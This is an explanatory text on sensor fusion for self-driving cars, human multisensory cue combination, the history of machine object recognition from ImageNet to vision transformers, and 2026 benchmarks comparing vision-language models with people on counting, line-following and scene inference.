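Suppose the car ahead is still about 50 metres away, but the radar picks up an echo from a metal drain cover at 20 metres. The camera still measures 52. With the same weights as before, the fused distance is (52 + 16 × 20)/17 = 21.9 metres, where there is no car. The calculated standard deviation is still 0.97 metres, because the variance formula does not include the readings and so gives the same result whether or not the sensors agree.

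An outlier test compares the disagreement with what ordinary errors would produce. The difference between the camera and radar readings should have a standard deviation of √(16 + 1) = 4.1 metres. The actual difference of 32 metres is 7.8 times as large, which ordinary errors would almost never cause. The test can detect a fault, but it can't determine which sensor is wrong. A third source, such as a lidar reading of 50.2 metres, can identify the faulty sensor. The Kalman filter's prediction often serves the same purpose, since a car that was 51 metres away a tenth of a second ago cannot now be at 20.

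Such tests can accept bad readings and reject good ones. A sensor that drifts by a few centimetres a second may pass every time, because each reading is close to a prediction that the earlier bad readings have already shifted. If the software has made its variance too small, for example by counting copies as new evidence, its gates become too narrow. It then rejects correct readings as outliers and its estimate moves further from the truth, which engineers call divergence.

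A majority vote among sensors can also be wrong. In fog, for example, cameras and lidar can both miss an obstacle that only the radar detects. The dispute over whether self-driving cars need lidar is partly about what to do when sensors disagree.

### How people combine their senses

People use something close to inverse-variance weighting. Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four people to compare the heights of virtual bars by sight, by touch or by both. Kristiansen, Scheller and colleagues (2025) call the experiment seminal in *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*. The bars were about 55 millimetres tall. A 3D display showed them, while motorised devices pushed back against the finger and thumb. Each trial presented two bars for a second each, and people said which was taller. The experimenters made sight less reliable by scattering the dots that made up the image,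 using four levels of noise.

They first measured the smallest difference that people could reliably detect with each sense alone. It was about 8.5% of the bar's height for touch, and for sight it rose from 4% with a clear image to 20% with the noisiest. Variance is proportional to the square of this threshold, so inverse-variance weighting predicts a weight for sight of about 0.82 with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest.

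The experimenters then made the two senses disagree by up to 6 millimetres, which none of the participants noticed. If a bar looked 58 millimetres tall and felt 52, the predicted judgement was about 57 with a clear image and 53 with the noisiest image. People's judgements came close to these predictions. People also detected smaller differences with both senses than with either alone, roughly as predicted. The noise varied at random between trials, so they must have adjusted the weights within about a second.

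Four people is a small sample, but later experiments found similar behaviour in other tasks. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, had 34 students judge the size of coin-like disks held out of sight between finger and thumb. The students could judge size from the spread of their fingers and from the dent the disk's edge made in each fingertip. The researchers compared inverse-variance weighting with a plain average and with using only the best cue. Inverse-variance weighting best matched 8 of 12 people in the first experiment, 8 of 11 in the second and 10 of 11 in the third. The third experiment is the most informative because it included non-circular disks that made the cues conflict, so the three rules predicted clearly different answers.

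Other experiments have found that people depart from the optimum. Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, tested 36 people on locating flashes and bursts of noise, blurring the flashes until each person could locate them about as well as the sounds. The combined judgements were about as precise as the theory predicts, but people gave too much weight to sight. This excess was statistically significant for 20 of the 36 individually.

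These results are compatible because moderate errors in the weights increase the variance only slightly. For two equally reliable senses, the best weights are 0.5 each, which reduce the variance to 50% of a single sense's. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 still reduce it to 52%, and such a small difference is hard to detect.

In some tasks the loss is larger. *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination* (Arnold, Petrie and colleagues, 2019) found that people gained less than predicted from combining sight and sound when they judged location or the rate of a repeating signal. Kristiansen and colleagues had 30 people judge the weight of jars by looking at the sand inside, by holding them, or both. Of the 30, 24 did better with both senses than with their best single sense, but the group did worse than the optimum. The optimum assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and *Information-Theoretic Measures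 of Metacognition* points out that someone who perfectly combines cues with other kinds of errors can appear to fall short.

People may also misjudge how reliable a signal is. In *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making*, people used a sound and a cloud of dots to locate a hidden source. When the cloud's centre was offset from the source by a random amount, they gave the dots too much weight. Fusion software would make a similar mistake if it accounted for the camera's error in measuring a sign's position but not for the distance between the sign and the junction it refers to.

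Combining cues also depends on experience. Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026), in *Learning new perceptual skills*, had 78 people judge depth from two familiar visual cues, the size of an object and the difference between the two eyes' images. As a group they combined these almost optimally, and 52 of the 70 people in that analysis judged depth better with both cues than with their best single one. The researchers also spent an hour teaching them that the pitch of a tone indicated depth. Adding the tone to a familiar cue helped only 31 of 63 people, and the group as a whole did not improve. Children typically do not combine even familiar senses as adults do until late childhood, often after the age of 8 to 13, depending on the task.

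People also have to work out whether two signals belong together, the same problem as data association. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, presented 19 people with lights and tones at five positions and asked where each came from. They estimated the errors at 2.1 degrees for sight and 9.2 degrees for hearing. If people always merged the two signals, inverse-variance weighting would shift the sound's perceived position about 95% of the way towards the light.

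Instead, the light's influence weakened as the two moved apart. Körding and colleagues explained this with a model that calculates the probability p of a common cause and then uses

estimated position = p × (merged estimate) + (1 − p) × (separate estimate).

The model had only four adjustable parameters but accounted for 97% of the variation in people's answers. A model that always merged the signals fitted far worse. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review of such experiments, confirms that the change from merging signals to separating them is gradual. An outlier test with a fixed threshold instead uses a reading in full if it falls within the threshold and discards it otherwise.

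### From positions to intentions

A driver also needs to know what other road users are doing and what they will do next. These questions belong to the higher levels of the JDL model described earlier, which takes its name from the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a defence group that set up a panel on data fusion in the mid-1980s. At the junction with the parked van, the model's levels might correspond to the following:

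- Level 0, signals: remove noise from the radar echoes and correct the distortion of the camera's lens.
- Level 1, objects: a pedestrian is 12 metres away and walking at 1.4 metres per second.
- Level 2, situation: she is heading for the bus, and the van hides her from one of the cyclists.
- Level 3, threat: if she keeps walking, she will be in the car's path in two seconds.
- Level 4, the process itself: analyse that part of the image more often.

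Later versions added levels for the human user and for the mission. Critics object that the numbering suggests a fixed order. In practice, results at one level improve results at others. For example, knowing that the pedestrian is heading for the bus improves the prediction of her position.

The methods for level 1 are mature because engineers agree on what to estimate and how to check it. A position is a set of numbers, physics limits how quickly it can change, and an accurate survey can show how far off an estimate is. Levels 2 and 3 lack most of this. There is no standard list of situations, and ten road users form 45 pairs in which one might affect the other. No instrument can measure intentions, so engineers can't check the software's estimates of them against a measurement. Even asking a pedestrian what she intends might not help, because she may not have decided.

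Li distinguishes uncertainty from unobservability. A car with an imperfect speedometer can still estimate its speed and position, but a car with no motion sensor can infer neither. A pedestrian's intention is somewhere in between. Her gaze, posture and pace give some information about it, but how much depends on the person, the place and local habits, so these cues have no known variance like the radar's variance of 1.

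The pedestrian's intentions also depend on what the car does. She may wait if it speeds up and cross if it slows down, so the software has to consider the car's next move when predicting hers. Averaging works well for distances but can give absurd results for predictions of behaviour. If in three seconds she is equally likely to be on the kerb or four metres into the road, her average position is two metres into the road, where she is unlikely to be. The software therefore has to keep both possibilities and choose an action that is safe for each.

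## How did machines learn to recognise objects, and where have they matched people?

Object recognition means naming what is in an image. For decades researchers tried to write down what objects look like. Since 2012 nearly all of them have instead trained neural networks to learn this from examples. Machines now beat people on the benchmark that started this change, but people are still better at recognising an object from its overall shape.

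### Hand-written features

The earliest programs recognised objects using models that people had designed. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, dates this work from the 1970s to the 1990s in *The Next Frontier in AI* (2025). Some researchers described objects as assemblies of simple solids such as cylinders. Others described them as parts joined by springs, so that a face was two eyes, a nose and a mouth whose spacing could stretch a little to fit different people. Li calls the models mathematically beautiful but says they didn't work.

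In the early 2000s researchers began letting software learn from examples how to combine visual features, though they still chose the features themselves. One simple feature is a vertical edge. The software can find one using a three-by-three grid of weights, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. It lays the grid over nine pixels, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the weight on top of it, and adds up the results. If each pixel in the left column has a brightness of 10 and each pixel in the right column 90, the total is 3 × 90 − 3 × 10 = 240. On a patch of even brightness the total is zero. Sliding the grid across the image produces a map of its dark-to-light vertical edges.

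An engineer can write that grid quickly, but nobody knows how to write one for a poodle. Li and Krishna (2022) explain in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that a template had to reflect a huge variety of images to be useful, and designing one by hand from that many images was not feasible. The most popular set of test images at the time covered only 20 kinds of object.

### Convolutional networks

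A convolutional network slides the same kind of grid, called a filter, over the image, but training sets the weights. Each layer has dozens or hundreds of filters. The second layer slides its filters over the maps from the first, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and stripes, and later layers can respond to combinations of those. The last layer scores each category. For each training image, software works out how much each weight contributed to the error in those scores and adjusts that weight slightly.

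Because the same filter slides across the whole image, a network that has learned to detect a dog's ear in one corner can detect it anywhere else in the image. But a three-by-three filter covers only three pixels across, and each further layer of such filters adds two, so ten layers cover 21 pixels. Networks widen this area faster by shrinking the maps between layers, but they still build everything from small local patterns.

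Yann LeCun and colleagues had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits since about 1989, and the networks that beat people at recognising German road signs were also convolutional. Fei-Fei Li attributes the long delay until 2012 to a shortage of computing power and data. Graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once, eventually supplied the computing power.

### The ImageNet contest

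ImageNet supplied the data at a time when most of the field was working on algorithms. Li and her colleagues collected 15 million photographs from the internet and sorted them into 21,841 categories, including more than 800 kinds of bird. Between 2007 and 2009, about 50,000 online workers in 167 countries checked the labels. Search engines tended to return centred portraits, so the team also searched for phrases like "German shepherd in the kitchen".

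The annual ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017 and used a smaller set, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Each system gave five guesses per test image, and the image counted as an error only if none matched the label.

In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It made about 41% fewer errors, which Li and Krishna mistakenly describe as 41% higher accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 74% to 85%, a far bigger jump than the contest had seen before. Within about a year most of the field had switched to neural networks. The winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015, when a network with 152 layers beat the 5.1% error rate usually cited for people. The contest ended after the best accuracy reached 97.3%.

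Researchers also found that a network trained on ImageNet, the contest's dataset, could learn a related task, such as detection, from far fewer examples than an untrained network needed. For years, they built almost every vision system by starting with a network pretrained on ImageNet.

### One student's score

The 5.1% error rate came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised on 100 images and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12%. If the second person's result had been the baseline, machines would have passed it in 2013 or 2014 instead of 2015.

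Neither figure measures how well people see. The contest's categories include about 120 breeds of dog, and someone who sees a terrier clearly may not know its breed. People also made errors because they forgot that the correct label was among the 1,000 options. A network has neither problem because it has trained on every category.

The labels were also flawed. In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabelled the test images and allowed several correct answers for each, since a photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mug. Recent progress was substantially smaller when measured with the new labels. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the original labels were wrong.

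The fairest comparison is probably one that Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues published in 2020. They trained five people on the task and scored people and networks against carefully checked labels. Only the newest networks matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things, people were 4% more accurate than the best network. On a second set of photographs, which another team had gathered by following ImageNet's original procedure, people scored the same as before, but every network did worse and people's lead on objects grew to 10%.

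Machines reached parity with people on ImageNet in about 2020, not 2015, partly because they were good at identifying kinds of dogs and birds. They lost accuracy on new photographs of the same kinds of things, which is a mild case of distribution shift. Human baselines are still often based on only a few people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tests how vision models group what is in an image, uses answers from ten observers as its human baseline for silhouettes.

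### Vision transformers and captions

In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which removes the restriction to small neighbourhoods. It cuts an image into square patches, typically in a 14-by-14 grid, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In each layer, a calculation called attention updates each patch's list using information from all the other patches.

For each patch, the network computes three further lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between patch i and patch j is

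s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and d is the length of the lists. The network turns the scores into weights that add up to one,

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_im), summing over all patches m,

and the new description of patch i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a patch shows a bicycle wheel, and its scores are 3 with the other wheel, 1 with the frame and 0 with a piece of sky. If these were the only patches, the weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The patch takes most of its new information from the other wheel, even if that wheel is at the far side of the image.

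This flexibility requires more computation and more training data. With 196 patches, a transformer has to score 38,416 pairs in each layer, and doubling the image's width and height makes that sixteen times as many. It also has to learn from data what is built into a convolutional network, such as the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to belong together. The first vision transformers did worse than good convolutional networks when trained only on the ImageNet contest's images, but did better than them after training on 300 million images.

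Labelling images by hand on that scale is hard to sustain, so researchers turned to captions that people had already written. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. During training, the software compares every image in a batch with every text, then adjusts the networks so that the lists for true pairs become more similar and the others less similar.

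To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a bus" and picks the closest match. It matched the accuracy of a well-known 2015 network on ImageNet without using any of the contest's labelled training images. Users could add a category by typing its name. Self-supervised training, an alternative, needs no labels or captions. Meta's DINOv2 learned largely by producing matching numerical descriptions for different crops of the same photograph. Many vision-language models use an image network trained in one of these two ways as their visual encoder.

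### Outlines, distances and shapes

The same methods have spread from naming objects to outlining and measuring them. Older segmentation systems were limited to a fixed list of categories. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, accepts a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every example in an image or video. This is a large advance, but Meta put SAM 3 at only 75–80% of human performance on a benchmark with 270,000 concepts.

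Depth estimation rarely has a human baseline, because nobody can label a photograph with the distance at each of a million pixels. Researchers instead compare a network's output with laser measurements. A network that estimates distances in metres from a single photograph relies on what it has learned about the usual sizes of objects.

Having several photographs of a scene removes much of the guesswork from reconstructing it in 3D. Programs used to do this by matching points between the images, then solving for the camera positions in a long series of steps. VGGT, a transformer that researchers at Oxford and Meta published in 2025, takes between one and hundreds of images and outputs the camera positions, depths and 3D points directly, often in under a second. Depth Anything 3, which ByteDance released in November 2025, does much the same with greater accuracy. Machines are well ahead of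 people on this task, since people can judge a room's layout only roughly.

Other systems generate the parts that no photograph shows. From one picture of a parked van, they can produce a complete 3D van, but its far side is only a plausible guess. The guess is good enough for a video game but a poor basis for deciding whether a pedestrian is behind the van.

### Do vision systems need explicit 3D?

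Researchers disagree about whether a machine that acts in the world should build such 3D models. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT argued in a blog post that it may not need to. He cited the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat methods with human knowledge built in. Sitzmann counts 3D models as built-in knowledge of this kind. He expects computer vision to stop being a separate subject as networks learn to turn camera images directly into actions.

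Fei-Fei Li takes the opposite view. Her example is a scene with a cat and a glass about to tip off a table. A computer can identify the glass, but a person also understands its shape, its position and its relation to the table and the cat, and moves to catch it. She thinks computers need to translate 2D images into 3D models to do the same. Her company, World Labs, builds such models, so she has a commercial interest in this view.

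Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) replies to Sitzmann. Its simplest objection is that much of computer vision is not meant to guide action. Engineers use it to measure parts, and biologists to analyse animal behaviour. The paper accepts that Sitzmann may be right about narrow robot tasks such as navigation or picking up simple objects. However, it describes the best robot hands as about as clumsy as a dog's jaw, and doubts that ordinary video contains enough information about contact to teach robots to handle objects with precision.

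The reply also rejects the label "hand-crafted" because depth and shape, unlike grammar rules, which people invented, are physical quantities that instruments can measure. Doctors treat a CT scan as raw data even though a computer reconstructs it from X-rays, and the reply argues that 3D reconstructions from photographs should be treated the same way.

This is true, but a network might still do better by working out depth internally, in whatever form suits the task, than by producing a 3D model for another program to read. VGGT partly supports both sides. Its output is explicit 3D, but its designers built very little geometry into the network and left it to learn the rest, in line with the bitter lesson.

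The most testable argument in Brown University's reply is about data. VGGT and an earlier system, DUSt3R, trained on 8 to 20 million pairs of images and 3D points, while a robot model called DreamDojo trained on 44,000 hours of video. At 30 images a second, that is about 4.8 billion images, or at least 240 times as many. The comparison is rough because consecutive video frames are nearly identical, the systems do different jobs, and a single 3D pair can include measured positions for hundreds of thousands of pixels. The reply also notes that DUSt3R and VGGT benefited from earlier training on 2D images, and that the advantage needs further measurement. A fair test would train the same robot on the same budget with and without 3D data.

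Experiments suggest that people, at least, use 3D shape to recognise objects. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, tested how adding shading and shadows to pictures of objects affected recognition. The additions helped people mainly when they saw the object from an unusual angle, where the outline alone is a poor guide to its shape, but helped networks mainly with familiar angles. This is probably because people used the shading to work out a solid shape, whereas networks used it to match the picture to similar ones from training.

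A network given 3D data may still not use the whole shape. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, from March 2026, compared people with two networks, Point Transformer and DGCNN, on clouds of 3D points. Both networks were about as accurate as people under standard conditions. When the researchers removed points or distorted the local geometry, Point Transformer's accuracy declined gradually, as people's did, but accuracy dropped sharply for DGCNN, which relies mostly on local geometry.

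### Texture or shape

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that trained networks become sensitive to shape. Their networks classified about 40% of silhouettes correctly. This gave reason to doubt the suspicion, now about a decade old, that networks rely on local detail and could score well on ImageNet by recognising a cat's fur without using its outline.

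Later experiments were less encouraging. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) covered each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. The network's first choice matched the shape for only 5 of the 40, and the correct shape ranked 209th on average among its 1,000 labels. In 2019 another team ran a similar test with images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", while networks mostly answered "elephant", a preference for texture over shape that researchers named texture bias.

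Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, rearranged animal silhouettes in a way that kept the local curves but disrupted the overall shape. This lowered people's accuracy but not that of deep networks, which suggests that the networks had not been using the overall shape.

"Texture" may be the wrong word for the cue that convolutional networks rely on. In 2025, researchers at BIFOLD, a Berlin AI institute, revisited the 2019 experiment. They suppressed one cue at a time instead of making two compete, and found that the networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the curve of an ear. This fits Baker and Elder's result well. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) still argues that purely convolutional networks are texture-biased because of their architecture, and that more data will not fix this.

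Evidence on whether this weakness can be fixed is mixed. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision (2025)* tested over 1,000 models on drawings with most of the outline erased, so that a pan became a set of disconnected dashes. The vast majority failed, and only those trained on about 5 billion images began to approach human performance. Doshi (2025) reports that ordinary convolutional networks don't join such fragments into contours either, but can learn to with extra training. This counts against the strongest version of Kayyam's claim.

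Architecture seems to matter. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models (2025)* tested 86 models on pairs of pictures made from the same pieces, arranged to show a different object in each. A network that only counts the pieces can't get both right. The best models were transformers with self-supervised or image-text training, including DINOv2. When the researchers stopped distant patches from exchanging information, performance collapsed.

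The order of training may also matter. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu and colleagues (2025) imitated how a baby's sight matures by training networks on blurred, low-contrast images that gradually became sharper. These networks relied on shape more strongly than any reported before. Blurred images contain no fine texture, so the networks at first have to learn from other cues, such as shape.

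### Cats made of crosses

In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a broad comparison in the journal *iScience*. They tested people and more than 200 networks, with many different designs and kinds of training, on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa, describes three of the alterations:

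- solid black silhouettes, which kept the outline and removed everything inside it;
- patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline;
- many small objects lined up to fill the picture, which kept the internal details but destroyed the usual outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever the overall outline was the only clue. Networks trained on both images and text were considerably more human-like overall than the rest, but lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested it in isolation.

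A follow-up experiment filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks failed completely, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematode worms. Swissinfo's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, says the human ability to recognise objects by their overall shape is still unmatched.

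The wrong answers are less absurd than they sound, because all four are categories in the ImageNet contest and a picture full of small crosses does look like a crossword. If a network has to give one label, it can describe the filling ("crossword") or the outline ("cat"), and the experimenters had decided that the outline counted. But the networks also did worse than people on the black silhouettes, where that objection doesn't apply because there is no competing pattern.

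It is less clear whether the networks lack the ability or just the training. People grow up seeing shadows, road signs and cartoons, while most training images are ordinary photographs. Extra training helped with broken contours, and in the 2026 study of shading it also reduced texture bias when texture didn't help tell the objects apart. I expect similar training to close part of the gap on silhouettes, but a network that needs special training for each new kind of picture is still less adaptable than a person.

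The New York researchers argue that the weakness matters for self-driving cars and robots, because fog, dusk and obstructions remove detail and leave a rough outline. That is plausible, but they used altered pictures in their tests rather than real foggy roads, and a car with lidar or radar does not depend on the camera alone.

Networks also differ from people on ordinary photographs. When Google DeepMind (2025) asked which of a fox, a starfish and a cat was the odd one out, people chose the starfish but the model chose the cat. The researchers found systematic disagreements like this across many vision models, so a network may name three animals correctly and still group them differently from a person.

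### In what sense is recognition solved?

Recognition reached benchmark parity by about 2020 on the stricter comparison. It also meets the usable cost standard, since phones now sort photographs by the faces in them. It has not reached everyday parity. Networks lost some accuracy on new photographs while people kept theirs, and people can identify a cat from its outline, whatever fills the outline.

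Whether recognition is reliable enough to run without human supervision depends on the job. Photo search already runs this way, because a wrong result wastes only a second of the user's time. Reading medical scans requires much greater reliability, and Li and Krishna point out that the ImageNet approach does not transfer well to them. ImageNet contains no tumours, and the online workers who can label everyday photos cannot label mammograms.

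## What do the best models of 2026 still fail to see?

Vision-language models can answer open questions about a picture, so researchers can test much more than whether they name objects correctly. In 2026 several teams tested the best models on questions that most people find easy. By November the strongest models could usually follow a tangled line to its end, which most models could not do in January. They still counted badly, misjudged depth and size, and often misread what people in a scene were doing. On some of these tests people scored about 40 points higher than the best model, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions.

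### Puzzles from children's books

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first of these tests, BabyVision, in January. The team took puzzle types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, searched the web for similar images, and wrote 388 questions. Two experts checked each question. The test includes mazes, odd-one-out puzzles, folded paper and stacks of blocks, and needs almost no reading or general knowledge.

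Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered all 388 questions and scored 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 49.7% over three runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

The averages hide large differences between puzzles. Adults scored 100% on counting the blocks in a stack, including the hidden ones, while the best model scored 20.5%. On one type of line-following puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero. Adults scored only 80% on puzzles that involved finding two identical figures among many similar ones, where the best model scored 26.5%.

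Chen and colleagues also gave a 20-question version to 80 children from a single school, 20 each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. The children had one 45-minute class period. A chart in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* shows that the three-year-olds scored about 40%, the six-year-olds about 65% and the twelve-year-olds about 88%. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 45%, GPT-5.2 about 20% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12%.

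This is weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. Each question is worth five points, so Gemini 3 Pro was roughly one question ahead of the three-year-olds and four behind the six-year-olds. The researchers say three-year-olds solve the tasks effortlessly, which is hard to reconcile with that age group's score of 40%. Some of the youngest children may also have seen well enough to answer but misunderstood the question or lost interest. The adult baseline is more useful because it covers the whole benchmark.

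### From 50% to about 70% within a year

In January 2026 the best publicly downloadable model scored 22.2% on BabyVision. By June the Chinese company Moonshot AI had reported 68.5% for its publicly downloadable model Kimi K2.6, according to LLM Stats, a website that lists benchmark scores.

That is very fast progress, but some of it may not come from better visual perception. Moonshot staff helped create BabyVision, and the team also collected 1,400 similar questions for training, so newer models may have been trained on this kind of puzzle. Scores also depend on test conditions, which developers choose for themselves when they report results. A model that can run code to crop and enlarge an image often does much better than one that has to answer immediately.

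*Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, a June 2026 article from Understanding AI, describes a similar change on the writer's own set of problems. Until recently, leading models struggled to read an analog clock or count the items in a picture. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many of the problems that the best models of 2025 could not, but the writer judged their geometric reasoning to be about as good as a young child's.

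Part of the weakness comes from how models receive images. *ResVision* (November 2026) describes a different way of resizing images and letting models inspect parts of them without losing the context. With this method, average BabyVision accuracy across four models, weighted by the number of questions, rose from 44% to 72%. The adult scores in this table come from the original study.

| BabyVision questions | Adults | Four models, asked directly | Same models with ResVision |
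|---|---|---|---|
| Fine differences (163) | 92% | 42% | 78% |
| Spatial perception (91) | 95% | 40% | 68% |
| Following lines and paths (83) | 95% | 40% | 51% |
| Visual patterns (51) | 98% | 64% | 90% |

The models came within eight points of adults on patterns but remained 44 points behind on lines and paths. A sharper view of the image only slightly improves their performance on lines and paths.

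### HumanSightBench: good at lines, bad at counting

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in November on a much larger set of 2,876 questions covering 21 abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, at 65.6%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max at 63.9%. A model got credit for a question if at least one of its three tries was right.

GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on recognising patterns in grids, 89.9% on shapes and 84% on tracing lines. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 28% on tracing lines. However, there were only 25 line-tracing questions, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 21. If they were a random sample of such puzzles, its true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 94%. They also cover a narrower task than the BabyVision group in the table above, which includes mazes and metro maps.

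Counting was by far the models' weakest ability. GPT-6 Astra did best, answering 36 of 131 questions correctly (27.5%), and the eight models averaged 16%. In an earlier round of testing, before the researchers updated the GPT-6 Astra results, for 62% of the counting questions no model gave a correct answer on any try.

One question showed a picture full of coloured rings and asked how many were the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer was 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries, and Kimi K2.6 answered 20, 18 and 16. The models wrote out what looked like careful region-by-region counts with coordinates, but their totals were wrong and inconsistent.

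This example also raises a doubt about the benchmark. Su and colleagues gave their human reviewers 60 seconds per question and meant to remove questions that required extensive manual counting. Counting 106 rings in that time means counting nearly two a second, which leaves no time to look for them. A regular arrangement might make this easier, but some counting questions still seem to be harder for people than the rest of the benchmark.

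Other failures are more clearly failures of sight. When a speech bubble contained the misspelled word "cirto", all four models that the researchers examined closely read it as "grito", the Spanish word for a shout, which belonged there. The same models looked at a panda hidden in zigzag stripes and answered cat, tiger or fox. Image-recognition networks have similar trouble with outlines filled with crosses. All four models also said that a cartoon fox was looking at the viewer, because its head faced forwards, although its eyes pointed left.

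The benchmark includes an older Alibaba model, Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking, which led the downloadable models on BabyVision in January. Comparing it with Qwen 3.8-Max on the same benchmark measures progress more fairly than comparing scores from different tests. Between the two models, the overall score rose from 32.4% to 63.9% and line tracing from 32% to 80%, but counting rose from 8.4% to only 22.9%.

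### What a scene implies

The answers to most questions on BabyVision and HumanSightBench are visible somewhere in the picture. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) designed the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* to test what people infer from a scene, such as why a man has stopped running after a bus. Their October benchmark has 288 questions about still images and 234 about silent videos. They rejected any question that a close-up of the right spot would answer.

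Twenty people scored 93.1% on the test, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. When the researchers withheld the pictures and videos, its score fell to 6.6%, so a model can't do well by guessing from the wording. Scale Labs, which runs the public ranking, has since listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%. The margins of error are about four points each way, too wide to tell which of the two models is better.

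Elorian built the benchmark with Scale AI, and its *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all got wrong on all three tries. One photograph shows a long shelf of law journals, and the question is whether two more would fit. The existing gaps have enough room, but the models answered that there was too little space. Another shows horses pulling ploughs with taut chains, which the models described as slack. A third shows a crew standing around a small aircraft they are preparing, with its access panels open. The models took them for visitors.

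Social questions were the hardest for 21 of the 25 models. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1% on them, while people scored 89.1%. Videos were also harder than still images for nearly every model, by 7.3 points on average. Some of that gap comes from how much of a video the model receives. Raising the limit from 10 frames per video to 500 increased GPT-6 Astra's score by 17.9 points.

The researchers tried to exclude questions of pure perception, but when they sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause, 53% involved something visible, such as an object's size or the direction a person was facing. Another 41% involved something the model had to infer, such as a hidden quantity or a motive, and only 5% were errors of logic. The boundary between the first two groups is debatable, since mistaking a mechanic for a visitor counts as a perceptual error here but depends on knowing what mechanics do. Still, most of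 the models' mistakes came before any long chain of reasoning could help.

Tools helped when Guo and colleagues ran some models on a subset of 388 questions inside programs that let them crop images, enlarge them and look again. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 59.3%. Claude Opus 5 typically took 72 steps per question, for something that people often judge at a glance. The tools corrected many cases of a missed clue or a misidentified object, but hardly any in which the model mistook objects that overlap in the image for objects that line up in space. Enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth, and there were 102 of those errors without tools and 101 with them.

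### Right answers without seeing, and seeing without the name

Scores based only on final answers can overstate how well a model sees, because a model can misperceive a picture and still answer correctly. *Do You See Me* (2025), another benchmark of visual perception, reports that 29% of one leading model's correct answers rested on a misperception. A model might, for example, count five chairs where there are six and still correctly answer that there are enough for four guests. Su and colleagues show a milder case, in which a model answered a question about a table correctly but pointed to the wrong cell as its evidence.

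Models can do fairly well on some visual tests without seeing the pictures. MMMU is a popular benchmark of college-level questions about diagrams, charts and photographs. Chen and colleagues cite a score of 92.8% on it for Gemini 3 Pro, the model that got half of BabyVision wrong. They also cite an earlier finding that models could reach 42.9% on MMMU with no images. Gemini's high score shows that it knows a great deal and can apply it to pictures, but is poor evidence that it can follow a line.

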